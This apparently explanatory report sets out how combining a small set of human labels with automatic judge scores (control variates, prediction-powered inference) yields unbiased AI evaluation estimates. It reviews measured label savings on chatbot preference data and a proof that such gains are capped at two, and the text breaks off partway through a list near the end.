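# How many human labels automatic judges save in AI evaluation: the measured gains

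## How label savings are defined and calculated

Developers of AI systems often need an average of human opinion, such as the share of a system's answers that readers would accept or the mean grade that professional translators would give its translations. The direct way to measure this is to collect human labels, each of which is one person's verdict on one item. Labels are slow and expensive to collect, particularly when the reader has to be a doctor or a lawyer. An automatic judge is any program that can score thousands of items for little money. Many judges are language models with grading instructions. Others are reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, or older text metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

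Automatic judges make mistakes, so their scores cannot simply replace human labels. But a team can combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge scores and still get an unbiased estimate of the average human verdict, meaning one that is right on average over repeated samples. The judge scores reduce the estimate's random error, and evaluators often express this reduction as a number of human labels saved. In published measurements on language tasks, the combined estimate has mostly been as precise as one made from about 1.05 to 3 times as many human labels alone. The gain depends most on the correlation (ρ), which is the Pearson correlation between human labels and judge scores across items.

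Suppose a team has built a question-answering assistant and wants to know what share of its answers people would accept. The team draws 2,000 answers from its logs, runs a judge over all of them, and sends a random 200 of them to human raters. Let n be the number of items with human labels and M the number of items the judge has scored, including those n. Here n = 200 and M = 2,000. The true share, which the team does not know, is 70%.

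### The judge's own average

The team could use no human labels and average the 2,000 judge scores. Suppose the judge gives each answer a pass or fail and is lenient, passing 94% of the answers that people would accept but also 40% of those they would reject. If people would accept 70% of all answers, the judge's scores would average 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 40% = 77.8%, nearly eight points too high. Scoring two million answers would reduce the random variation around 77.8% but would not remove this error. With 2,000 scores, the usual 95% interval is only ±1.8 points, so the team would report a range of 76.0% to 79.6%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate of 70%.

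Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, write this bias as the rate of wrong passes times the share of bad answers, minus the rate of wrong fails times the share of good ones. Here that is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.06 × 0.70 = 0.078. The two products cancel only by chance. Both depend on the share of good answers, so a judge whose errors cancel for one system will generally be biased for a better or worse one. The team therefore cannot measure the bias once and subtract it from all later results. A high agreement rate does not rule out bias either, since this judge gives the same verdict as the raters on 84% of answers and still has a bias of 0.078.

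Judge-only intervals can fail badly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) simulated a case where the true mean was 0.55 and the judge's mean was 0.50. The judge-only interval's coverage, meaning how often it contained the true value, fell to nearly zero.

### Two routes to one estimator

Human raters label 200 of the 2,000 answers and accept 134, or 67%. The judge passes 150 of the same 200, or 75%, but 1,556 of the full 2,000, or 77.8%. By the judge's measure, the human sample contains slightly too many poor answers by chance, so 67% is probably too low.

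A control variate is a cheap quantity with a known average that one can use to cancel part of the random error in an estimate. The judge's score can play that part. Write H for the average human label on the n labelled answers, L for the judge's average on those same n answers, and A for the judge's average on all M. The corrected estimate is

estimate = H + λ(A − L)

The tuning weight λ sets how strongly the judge's scores count, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. For a pass-or-fail judge, the best λ is the share of passed answers that people would accept minus the share of failed answers that they would accept. For this judge those shares are 85% and 19%, so the best λ is 0.66. For every percentage point by which the sample is short of passes, its expected shortfall in acceptable answers is 0.66 points. The sample is 2.8 points short of passes, so the correction adds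 about 1.8 points and raises the estimate from 67% to 68.8%.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used this estimator to grade summaries and answers to questions. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) applied it to win rates between chatbots.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) arrives at the same place from the other end. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average and use the labelled items to find out how far off it is:

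estimate = A + (H − L)

On the 200 labelled answers, the judge's average is 8 points above the raters', so the team subtracts 8 points from 77.8% and gets 69.8%. Rearranging the terms gives H + (A − L), which is the control-variate formula with λ fixed at 1. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) then let λ vary, which made the two methods the same estimator for a mean. This estimator is also a weighted average of the plain PPI result (69.8%) and the human-only result (67%). With λ = 0.66, the weights are 66% and 34%, and the team gets 68.8% again.

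Survey statisticians had developed both versions decades earlier. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares the formulas and shows that plain PPI for a mean is the difference estimator Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, while the tuned version is the generalised regression estimator, with λ serving as the regression coefficient. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) identifies a third source in 1990s work on missing data. This history mainly helps readers of evaluation papers recognise the same method under different names.

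The result is unbiased even if the judge is biased, because the labelled answers are a random draw from the pool. L therefore equals A on average, and the bracket A − L averages out to zero. That leaves the average of H, which is the human share. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same proof by showing that the expected judge score plus the expected gap between human and judge equals the expected human label. The proof doesn't require a good judge, so a poor one fails to help but doesn't bias the result.

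*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions the labelled sample must meet. The labelled items must come from the same population as the rest of the pool. If a team sends its raters only the answers the judge flagged, it will measure the judge's error on flagged answers and apply it to every answer. The judge must also not have learned from the labels that are later used to correct it. If it has, its errors on those items look smaller than they are, and the intervals come out too narrow.

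### Variance and the best λ

Let Y be the human label of a single answer and J its judge score. The human average H has variance Var(Y)/n. The bracket A − L takes a little more care, because the labelled answers are in both averages. It equals (1 − n/M) times the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and its average on the labelled ones, and its variance works out at Var(J) × (1/n − 1/M). Its covariance with H is −Cov(Y, J) × (1/n − 1/M). The minus sign is what makes the method work when judge and raters tend to agree: a batch of unusually good answers pushes H up and A − L down, and the two errors partly cancel. Adding the pieces gives

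variance = Var(Y)/n + (1/n − 1/M) × [λ² Var(J) − 2λ Cov(Y, J)]

The square bracket is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

best λ = Cov(Y, J) / Var(J)

This is the slope of a regression of human labels on judge scores. Put it back into the variance, use the fact that Cov(Y, J)² / Var(J) is ρ² Var(Y), and the whole expression shrinks to

variance = Var(Y)/n × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)]

With human labels alone the variance is Var(Y)/n. The ratio of the two is the effective sample size gain, which is how many times more human labels a human-only estimate would need for the same precision:

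gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/M))

As M grows this approaches 1/(1 − ρ²).

The lenient judge in the example has a correlation of 0.595 with the raters, or about 0.6. With n/M = 0.1, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.36 × 0.9) = 1.48, so the 200 labels give the same precision as about 296 labels would without the judge. For a true share of 70%, the 95% margin with human labels alone is 1.96 × √(0.21/200), or ±6.4 points. With the correction, it is ±5.2 points.

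Many papers write N for the unlabelled items only, so that N = M − n, and average the judge's scores over those. This multiplies the best λ by 1/(1 + n/N), which in the example changes it from 0.66 to 0.59, but the estimate and its variance stay the same. The variance formula in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) has N/(n + N) where the one above has 1 − n/M, and the two are equal.

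Tuning λ raises the lenient judge's gain to about 1.48, from 1.30 under plain PPI, which fixes λ at 1. With a weaker judge, plain PPI can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Suppose a judge's scores vary as much as the human labels do and correlate with them at 0.3. With a very large pool, plain PPI then has 1.4 times the variance of the human-only estimate, so 200 labels give only the precision that 143 would give without the judge. Under the best λ, the same judge gives a small gain of 1.10. In practice the team has to estimate λ from its own labels, which loses some precision when n is small; *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses that loss.

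Dorner and colleagues prove that when human labels and judge scores are both pass-or-fail, no unbiased estimator working from those labels and scores alone has a lower variance than the tuned one. With graded scores, the variance can sometimes be lowered further. Chen and colleagues point out that if human acceptance rises with the judge's score along a curve rather than a straight line, replacing each score with the average human label at that score can help. The limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still holds, with ρ calculated from the new scores.

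### How many judge scores are enough

Extra judge scores soon add little. With n at 200 and ρ at 0.6, a pool of 400 gives a gain of 1.22, one of 1,000 gives 1.40, and the example's 2,000 gives 1.48, against a limit of 1.56. Another 18,000 judge scores, for a pool of 20,000, would add the equivalent of only about 15 human labels, which may not justify the price of the calls. A large pool reduces the variance in the judge's average, but the team still has to estimate the gap between judge and raters from its 200 labelled answers. In simulations with 50 labels, Chen and colleagues saw the gain level off once there were about 10 to 20 unlabelled items for each labelled one.

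At the other extreme, if the judge has scored only the labelled items, A equals L and the correction vanishes. Chaganty and colleagues stress this because a team might otherwise run its metric on the labelled sample alone and expect a benefit.

The stronger the judge, the more judge scores it takes to get close to its maximum gain. The gain cannot exceed M/n, because M scores from even a perfect judge are equivalent to only M human labels. In the simulation by Martinon and colleagues, 500 labels and 1,000 further judge scores at a correlation of 0.9 gave about 1,100 effective labels, a gain of 2.2. The formula with M = 1,500 gives 2.17, while the limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) is 5.3.

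This assumes that the team cares about its assistant's answers in general and treats the 2,000 as a sample of them. If the team instead wants the share for exactly these 2,000 answers, the judge's average over them is a known constant. The variance formula that Mozer takes from survey sampling then multiplies the variances of the human-only and corrected estimates by the same factor, 1 − n/M. That factor cancels in the ratio, so the gain is 1/(1 − ρ²) for a pool of any size.

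### Converting between units

Studies report their savings in different units. Zhou and colleagues use the saving ratio, the share of human labels that a team can drop at equal precision, which equals ρ² when the pool is very large. Chaganty and colleagues call the ratio of variances "data efficiency", and Dorner and colleagues call it the "sample efficiency factor". Martinon and colleagues use effective sample size, which they define by the width of the confidence interval. Apart from details of estimation, all of these are functions of the same correlation. The table converts between them, and its last column shows how much of the gain remains when the judge has scored ten items for every labelled one.

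| Correlation ρ | Saving ratio ρ² | Gain, very large M | Interval width, human-only = 100% | Gain, M = 10n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.10 | 95% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.33 | 87% | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 1.56 | 80% | 1.48 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.96 | 71% | 1.79 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.78 | 60% | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.26 | 44% | 3.69 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10.3 | 31% | 5.33 |
| 0.995 | 99% | 100 | 10% | 9.18 |

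In the row for 0.5, "25% fewer labels", "1.33 times the sample" and "13% narrower intervals" all describe the same result, but a reader who met them in three different abstracts could easily think one was better than another. The interval figure is smaller than the label figure because the width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance. For a reported gain g, such as 1.33, the saving in labels is 1 − 1/g and the relative width is 1/√g.

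The gain also rises slowly at low correlations and steeply near 1. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the gain by less than half. A twofold gain requires a correlation of about 0.71, a tenfold gain about 0.95, and a hundredfold gain about 0.995 along with a pool of well over a hundred judge scores per label. Gains measured through statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, can be a little lower. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) puts the gain at about 1.5 for ρ² = 0.4, compared with 1.67 from the formula.

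For planning, the saving ratio is the handiest of the units, since it says that the number of labels a team needs falls by about ρ². In the example, a team content with a margin of ±6.4 points could get by with 133 labels in place of 200, a saving of a third; a very large pool would bring that to the full 36%. Chen and colleagues tried the rule on three biomedical datasets, each time planning for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fixed size:

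- For average blood pressure, a model with ρ² = 0.26 and 2,000 unlabelled patients cut the required labels from 187 to 142. That is 24%, close to the rule.
- For the proportions of two cell types, a model with ρ² = 0.97 cut them from 785 to 325. The rule alone would have promised about 24 labels, but there were only 500 unlabelled cells to draw on.
- For the rate of melanoma in skin images, the best model was fairly good at ranking sick above healthy, yet labels fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. Just 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and with so rare an outcome ρ² stayed below 0.05.

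When the researchers drew samples of the planned size from held-out data, the chance of detection was 81% to 83% in all three cases, which met the plans' target. The melanoma case is a reason to be cautious about treating a judge's ranking accuracy as evidence of savings.

Teams often want to measure the difference between two systems, and the same formulas apply. If both systems answer the same prompts, Y becomes the difference between the two human labels and J the difference between the two judge scores. The correlation between those differences determines the gain, and it can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either system alone. Mozer cautions against pooling the labels and applying a single correction to both systems. That correction cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other, so any difference in the judge's bias towards the two systems stays in the result,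 however many labels the team adds.

The last limit on ρ is noise in the raters' verdicts. One person's verdict reflects the quality of the answer, but also that person's taste and attention on the day, which no judge can predict. Chaganty and colleagues measured the two separately. When raters scored the overall quality of news summaries, their disagreement about the same summary had the same variance as the true differences between summaries. A metric that tracked average opinion perfectly would therefore correlate with single verdicts at only 0.71, and its gain could not exceed 2. When raters instead edited each summary into good shape and the amount of editing served as the score, the ratio of rater noise to real differences fell from 1.0 to 0.36, which raised the maximum gain to about 3.8.

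## Human preferences between chatbots: savings of 6 to 25 percent

Developers often compare two chatbots by win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer one chatbot's answer to the other's. The best-known source of such preferences is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. In each comparison, called a "battle", a visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Votes on a new model take time to arrive, and a company that keeps asking its own users to vote may annoy them. In the main measurements, automatic judges have replaced only about 6% to 25% of the votes.

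In the notation of the previous section, Y is now a single vote: 1 if the voter prefers the first model, 0 if the voter prefers the second, and 0.5 for a tie. The average of Y is the first model's win rate. J is the judge's preference between the same two answers. A language model such as GPT-4 can state its preference directly. A reward model scores each answer separately, and Zhou and colleagues turned the two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a preference with the formula

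J = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points for the first answer gives 0.88.

### Savings on a single pair of chatbots

Zhou and colleagues measured ρ², the squared correlation between the votes and the judge's preferences, on two public collections of votes. Their Chatbot Arena data held about 33,000 votes on 20 models, and 121 of the 190 possible pairs had more than 100 votes. MT-Bench held about 3,360 votes on six models, and 14 of the 15 possible pairs had more than 100 votes. The researchers computed ρ² for each of these pairs, then averaged the results.

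They tested GPT-4 and three openly available reward models: GRM-2B (two billion parameters), ArmoRM-8B and Skywork-8B (eight billion each). They also fine-tuned two of the reward models, training them further on existing votes. The gains in the table are 1/(1 − saving ratio), which assumes a very large pool of judge scores.

| Judge | Saving, Chatbot Arena | Gain | Saving, MT-Bench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
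| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 1.14 | 11.9% | 1.14 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 1.14 | 9.6% | 1.11 |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 1.12 | 5.7% | 1.06 |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 1.09 | 7.5% | 1.08 |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 1.21 | 10.9% | 1.12 |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 1.33 | 12.6% | 1.14 |

Instead of collecting 1,000 votes on a pair of chatbots, a team would need only 878 if it used GPT-4 as the judge, or 752 with the fine-tuned Skywork-8B. The corresponding correlations (ρ) are about 0.35 and 0.5. The smallest savings in the table are probably a little too high, because with only 100 votes on a pair, a judge that guessed at random would show a ρ² of about 1% on average.

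These correlations are low partly because every vote in a pair's win rate compares the same two models, so recognising that one is better overall doesn't raise a judge's correlation with the votes. The judge helps only if it can tell on which prompts people will prefer the model that usually loses. Many of the battles are close, and differences in taste between voters lower the correlation further.

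The much smaller ArmoRM-8B equalled GPT-4 as a judge on the Arena votes, and a team can run it on its own hardware. GPT-4 did not always answer in the required format, which left too few usable verdicts to calculate a saving for a few pairs.

### Fine-tuning the judge on past votes

When a developer releases a new model, Chatbot Arena already holds thousands of votes on older ones. Zhou and colleagues asked whether those votes could improve the judge for the new model. They treated each of the 20 Chatbot Arena models and six MT-Bench models in turn as the new one. Each time, they removed every battle that included that model, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the reward model on the remaining votes, and calculated the correlation only on the removed battles.

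The training made one pass through the votes, excluding ties, and adjusted the reward model so that J moved towards the answer each voter had chosen. It used none of the test battles, as the estimator requires. The training data did include battles between the removed model's opponents, which is realistic because a new chatbot's opponents are usually older models that already have votes. The team chose its training settings by testing them on the battles of one held-out model, which is a small leak because that model also counts in the average.

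Fine-tuning helped in all four cases. On the Arena votes, Skywork-8B's saving ratio rose from 8.3% to 24.8%, moving it from the weakest judge to the strongest. GRM-2B's rose from 10.6% to 17.1%, putting this two-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, both reward models improved by about five percentage points. The smaller improvement may be because MT-Bench has only a tenth as many votes to train on.

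The most likely reason for the higher correlation is that the reward models had originally learned preferences from other people and other prompts, and then learned from Arena votes what Arena visitors like. Another experiment by the same team is consistent with this. It treated GPT-4's verdict as the expensive label and used the reward models, without fine-tuning, to save GPT-4 calls. On the Arena battles, GRM-2B saved 22.8% of GPT-4's verdicts, compared with 10.6% of human votes. The figures were 16.0% and 12.2% for ArmoRM-8B, and 13.5% and 8.3% for Skywork-8B. On MT-Bench, too, all three predicted GPT-4's verdicts better than people's. The reward models could evidently judge answers much as GPT-4 did, but they matched the voters less well. Some of the difference may also come from GPT-4 being more consistent than many voters who each judge their own prompt.

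Fine-tuning takes computing time, and Skywork-8B needed four high-end graphics processors. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly to teams that expect to evaluate many future models, since the same trained judge can evaluate all of them.

### Predicted and observed savings

Zhou and colleagues used a bootstrap test to check whether the predicted savings hold when a team has to estimate λ from its votes. For each pair of models, they treated the average of all its votes as the true win rate. They drew a fixed number of those votes at random and recorded the squared errors of the human-only and corrected estimates. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, averaged the errors over the pairs, and plotted error against number of votes for each method.

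If the saving ratio is right, one can predict the corrected curve from the human-only curve. With the fine-tuned Skywork-8B, the corrected estimate should need about 301 votes (400 × (1 − 0.248)) to reach the same error as 400 human votes alone. When Zhou and colleagues shifted the whole human-only curve in this way, it lay on top of the corrected one. The corrected estimate's error also fell towards zero as votes were added, so estimating λ from the same votes caused no noticeable bias. Judge-only estimates kept a large error throughout, even with GPT-4 or the fine-tuned Skywork-8B as the judge.

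The match is good evidence that having to estimate λ reduces the saving only slightly at these sample sizes. It is weaker evidence that the saving would carry over to new data, because the researchers calculated the saving ratio and drew the curves from the same votes. They also compared each estimate with the average over a fixed set of battles, all of which the judge had scored. Getting the full saving requires a large pool of judge-scored battles when estimating a win rate on future prompts, but not when estimating the average over a fixed set.

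Zhou and colleagues also point out that a team can estimate its saving in advance by collecting a few votes and calculating ρ², though a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If the correlation across 100 votes is 0.35, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.16 to 0.51, which corresponds to a saving of 3% to 26%.

### Rating twenty chatbots at once

Arena places chatbots on one scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating and sets its probability of beating an opponent at 1/(1 + exp(opponent's rating − its own rating)). Arena fits the ratings to all the votes together by minimising a penalty for votes that the ratings predict badly. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extended prediction-powered inference to such ratings. It calculates the penalty from the judge's verdicts on a large set of battles, then corrects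 it with the difference between the human and judge penalties on the battles that humans labelled.

To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge about 16,000 Arena battles between 20 models. They then pretended that only a small number of the human votes were available and compared the resulting ratings with those from the full set. The effective sample size was 20% to 25% larger than with human votes alone. With 200 human votes and a range of other judges, the increase was 20% to 35%.

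By Zhou and colleagues' measure, a gain of 1.20 to 1.25 is a saving of 17% to 20%, and the best judge's 1.35 is a saving of 26%. The top results of the two studies are therefore almost the same. GPT-4o-mini did better here than GPT-4 did in the win-rate study, but the studies used different battles and estimated different quantities, so this does not show that GPT-4o-mini is the better judge. The labelled samples were also small for ranking 20 models. With 200 votes, each model appears in only about 20 labelled battles.

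The largest increase that Boyeau and colleagues report is about 50%, a gain of 1.5, and it has nothing to do with chatbots. They found it in two other experiments:

- The first estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The labels were the correct categories of the images, and each classifier's confidence in its own answer took the place of a judge score.
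- The second estimated how well seven protein models predict the effects of mutations. The labels were laboratory measurements, and predictions from a further protein model, VESPA, stood in for the missing ones.

Neither experiment involves human opinion, so the range of 20% to 35% is the better guide for planning a chatbot evaluation. In the protein experiment, only tuned PPI gave the 50% increase, and plain PPI did worse than using the laboratory measurements alone. Even CARP, a mediocre protein model, gave a gain of about 10% once λ was tuned.

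### What GPT-5.2's agreement rate implies

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, tested GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, on a public set of about 55,000 Arena battles. They removed the ties, which left 39,716 battles, and told the model to answer with only the letter of the better response. GPT-5.2 agreed with the voter in 68.34% of those battles.

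An agreement rate alone does not determine a correlation, but it does under a simple assumption. Write a for the agreement rate, and code a preference for the first answer shown as 1 and for the second as 0. Suppose that voters and judge each pick the first answer half the time, and that the judge's errors are equally common in both directions. Y and J then both have an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. They are both 1 in a share a/2 of battles, so their covariance is a/2 − 1/4, and

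ρ = (a/2 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 2a − 1

A judge that guesses at random agrees with voters half the time and has a correlation of zero. At 68.34% agreement, ρ is about 0.37 and ρ² is 13.5%, which gives a gain of just over 1.15, barely above the 1.14 that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because their figure averages over separate pairs of models and includes ties, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement.

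The balanced assumption is reasonable for the choice between "first answer" and "second answer" across the whole set, but it can fail badly for the win rate of one strong model. Xu and Sun wanted to estimate that rate for GPT-4-1106-Preview, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that had won 76% of its 5,360 battles. GPT-5.2's agreement rate was higher on those battles, at 72.05%, for which the balanced formula would give a correlation of 0.44 and a gain of 1.24. Xu and Sun measured a correlation of 0.1822, which gives a saving of 3.3% and a gain of only 1.03.

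Agreement was high on these battles because the voters and the judge both usually picked GPT-4-1106-Preview. A program that always picked that model would have agreed with voters 76% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 did, yet its correlation with them would have been zero. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 picked the model in about 80% of its battles. At those rates, the judge and the voters would agree about 66% of the time by chance, and the judge did only six percentage points better.

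Xu and Sun then ran the estimators on 100 to 500 human votes and another 1,000 or 2,000 battles that only the judge had scored. The standard tuned estimator made what they call a "marginal" improvement over human votes alone, as expected from a gain of 1.02 to 1.03 at those sample sizes.

They propose using only some of the judge's verdicts. A classifier uses the prompt and the two answers to predict whether GPT-5.2 will agree with the voter, and the estimator leaves out the judge's verdict wherever the classifier predicts disagreement. The same filter applies to labelled and unlabelled battles, so the estimate stays unbiased. The gain depends on how well the filtered score correlates with the votes.

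A simple example from the same paper shows how a filter can make a judge useful even when its scores have no overall correlation with human labels. Suppose the labels rise steadily with some feature of the items, while the judge's score falls until the feature reaches its average and then rises. The two halves cancel, so the tuned estimator sets λ to zero, ignoring the judge. If the estimator uses the judge only on the upper half, the variance falls by up to 16%, a gain of 1.19. On the chatbot votes, the filtered estimator had the lowest squared error at every sample size, but Xu and Sun show this in charts and do not convert it into votes saved. The classifier also has to learn from human votes, and any extra votes a team must collect for this should be included in the label count.

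### A larger gain with simulated voters

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, report a gain of about 1.5 for chatbot ratings. Their method is for sites that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare, for example by showing the top models more often. It corrects the resulting imbalance by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair of models. In an experiment with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the judge had scored, adding the judge reduced the mean squared error of the ratings by 35.6% (a gain of 1.55) and made the confidence intervals 19% narrower (a gain of 1.52). Under four rules for choosing pairs, the error fell by 30% to 36% (gains of 1.43 to 1.56).

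However, no people voted in this experiment. The prompts and answers were real, but the data set had no human preferences between pairs of answers, so the researchers simulated them with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B. The answer with the higher score counted as the preferred one, and close scores counted as a tie. The judge was an average of ten other automatic judges. The experiment therefore measured how well automatic judges predict the output of another model. Zhou and colleagues had already found this easier than predicting human preferences when they used GPT-4's verdicts as the labels.

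The weighting may also have enlarged the gain. A vote on a rarely chosen pair receives a large weight, which adds noise to the human-only estimate. Sargent and colleagues note that the judge's scores can reduce this noise too. The results are good evidence that the intervals remain valid when a site picks its comparisons adaptively, but weak evidence about how many human votes a team would save.

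### Other recent judges

Several other papers compare newer judges with human preferences but don't calculate a saving. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested three judges and five wordings of the instructions on 4,676 Arena battles. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 on small samples from existing preference data, including 40 pairs from HH-Helpful (assistant replies) and 40 from Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site). *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples of research plans. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and one human annotator judged the same 500 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

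Two of these papers give Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is zero at chance level and one when the verdicts are identical. For verdicts with two options, kappa equals the correlation if the judge chooses each option as often as the human does, and is slightly lower otherwise. The table uses kappa where a paper gives it and 2a − 1 elsewhere, so the gains it lists are estimates. They all assume a very large pool.

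| Judge | Human verdicts | Agreement | Estimated ρ | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over judges and wordings | 4,676 Arena battles | 69.6% | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.1 | 40 HH-Helpful pairs | 75% | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.1 | 40 Stack Exchange pairs | 65% | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | Experts on research plans | 75.3% | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experts on research plans | 73.9% | 0.27 | 1.08 |
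| GPT-4o-mini | One annotator, AlpacaEval | not used | 0.77 | 2.4 |

The Arena result is the most informative for this question because the sample is large and the votes come from the same crowd. Averaging across judges and wordings raised agreement by only 1.3 points over a single judge, which increases the gain from about 1.15 to 1.18 under the balanced formula. If the main problem were random variation in the judges' answers, averaging should have helped more.

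The samples of 40 pairs are too small for precise estimates. An observed agreement of 75% is compatible with true rates from about 62% to 88%, and therefore gains from 1.06 to 2.4. Agreement is again a poor guide to savings for the research plans. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than two points in agreement, yet their estimated savings are 19% and 7%.

The AlpacaEval result is far above the rest, even though GPT-4o-mini is the oldest judge in the table. This is probably because one annotator who applies the same standards to 500 pairs is more predictable than thousands of visitors who each judge an answer to their own question. A judge that predicts this annotator well could save many of that person's labels, but the average of those labels would reflect one person's opinion and could differ from the public's average.

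### Arena's own reward model

On 30 July 2026, Arena began publishing automatic scores for new models under the name AutoEval. The scores come from a reward model that the company trained on millions of its own votes. Arena says this model predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but does not give the underlying accuracy. If the general-purpose judges agree with voters about 68% of the time, as GPT-5.2 did, the reward model would agree with them 74% to 78% of the time, depending on whether the improvement is in percent or percentage points. With balanced verdicts, that would mean a gain of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. This rough estimate fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose largest saving also came from training a judge on Arena votes.

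Arena's announcement also reports a much higher correlation, above 0.98, between the automatic rankings and those from live votes. This is the wrong correlation to put into 1/(1 − ρ²), where it would suggest a gain of 25. It compares whole models, and each model's score averages many battles, so differences in taste largely cancel out. Saving votes depends on predicting single votes, which is much harder. AutoEval also uses the reward model's verdicts in place of human votes on a new model, so any bias towards the new model's style stays in its score until people have voted.

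For the ranking test, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. It still describes voters' preferences as "a moving target" and says training has to include recent votes as well as old ones. Zhou and colleagues held out one chatbot at a time but did not separate older votes from newer ones. Their 24.8% saving therefore shows that a fine-tuned judge can be useful on an unfamiliar chatbot, but not how long the saving would last as voters' expectations change.

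## When the judge is no better than the model it grades: a limit of two

Differences in taste between voters are one reason why judges save few labels. Another, which applies even when every label is correct, is that the newest models, which developers most want to evaluate, may be better at their task than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2025) proved that the gain in this situation cannot exceed a factor of two, however many answers the judge scores.

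### How the limit arises

The proof concerns pass-or-fail labels and verdicts. A share b of the model's answers is good according to the human labels. The judge passes a share p of the good answers (its true positive rate) and fails a share q of the bad ones (its true negative rate). These three numbers determine everything else. The judge passes a share s = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) of all answers, its agreement rate is bp + (1 − b)q, and its squared correlation with the labels is

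ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (s(1 − s))

The lenient judge in the question-answering example had b = 0.7, p = 0.94 and q = 0.6, which gives a ρ² of 0.35.

Dorner and colleagues used the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimator can be, to prove that no unbiased estimator using only these labels and verdicts can beat tuned PPI. They calculated the bound for three unknowns (b, p and q) and found that it equals the variance of the tuned estimator. Informally, a pass-or-fail judge sorts the answers into two groups, and a verdict gives information only about how common good answers are in its group. A straight line can pass through any two such shares, so a more elaborate method has no further information to use. The result doesn't cover methods that also read the prompts, such as Xu and Sun's filter, because they create a new score.

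The gain therefore depends on how high ρ² can be. The main theorem is that if the judge's agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2.

The condition compares how often the judge grades correctly with how often the model answers correctly. If the task is to sort items into two classes and the judge grades by comparing the model's answers with its own, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy at the task. The condition then means the judge is no more accurate than the model. In other tasks, the comparison is meaningful only if grading an answer is about as hard as producing one.

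Dorner and colleagues prove the theorem by using calculus to search for the highest possible ρ². Their appendix also has a second argument, written for graded scores, which is easier to follow in the pass-or-fail case. It starts from the uncertainty that remains once the judge has given its verdict. If a share r of the answers in a group is good, the labels in that group have a variance of r(1 − r). Let R be the average of this variance over all answers, passed and failed. With a very large pool of judge scores,

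gain = b(1 − b) / R

If we guess each label from the judge's verdict alone, the best guess in each group is the more common label. That guess is wrong for a share of answers equal to the smaller of r and 1 − r. Since the larger is at least one half, their product r(1 − r) is at least half that share. R is therefore at least half the error rate of the best guesses.

There are only four ways to guess:

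- Following the judge is wrong as often as the judge is, which under the theorem's condition is at least 1 − b of the time.
- Calling every answer good is wrong exactly 1 − b of the time.
- Calling every answer bad, or reversing the judge's verdicts, is wrong at least half the time, which is no better because 1 − b is at most one half.

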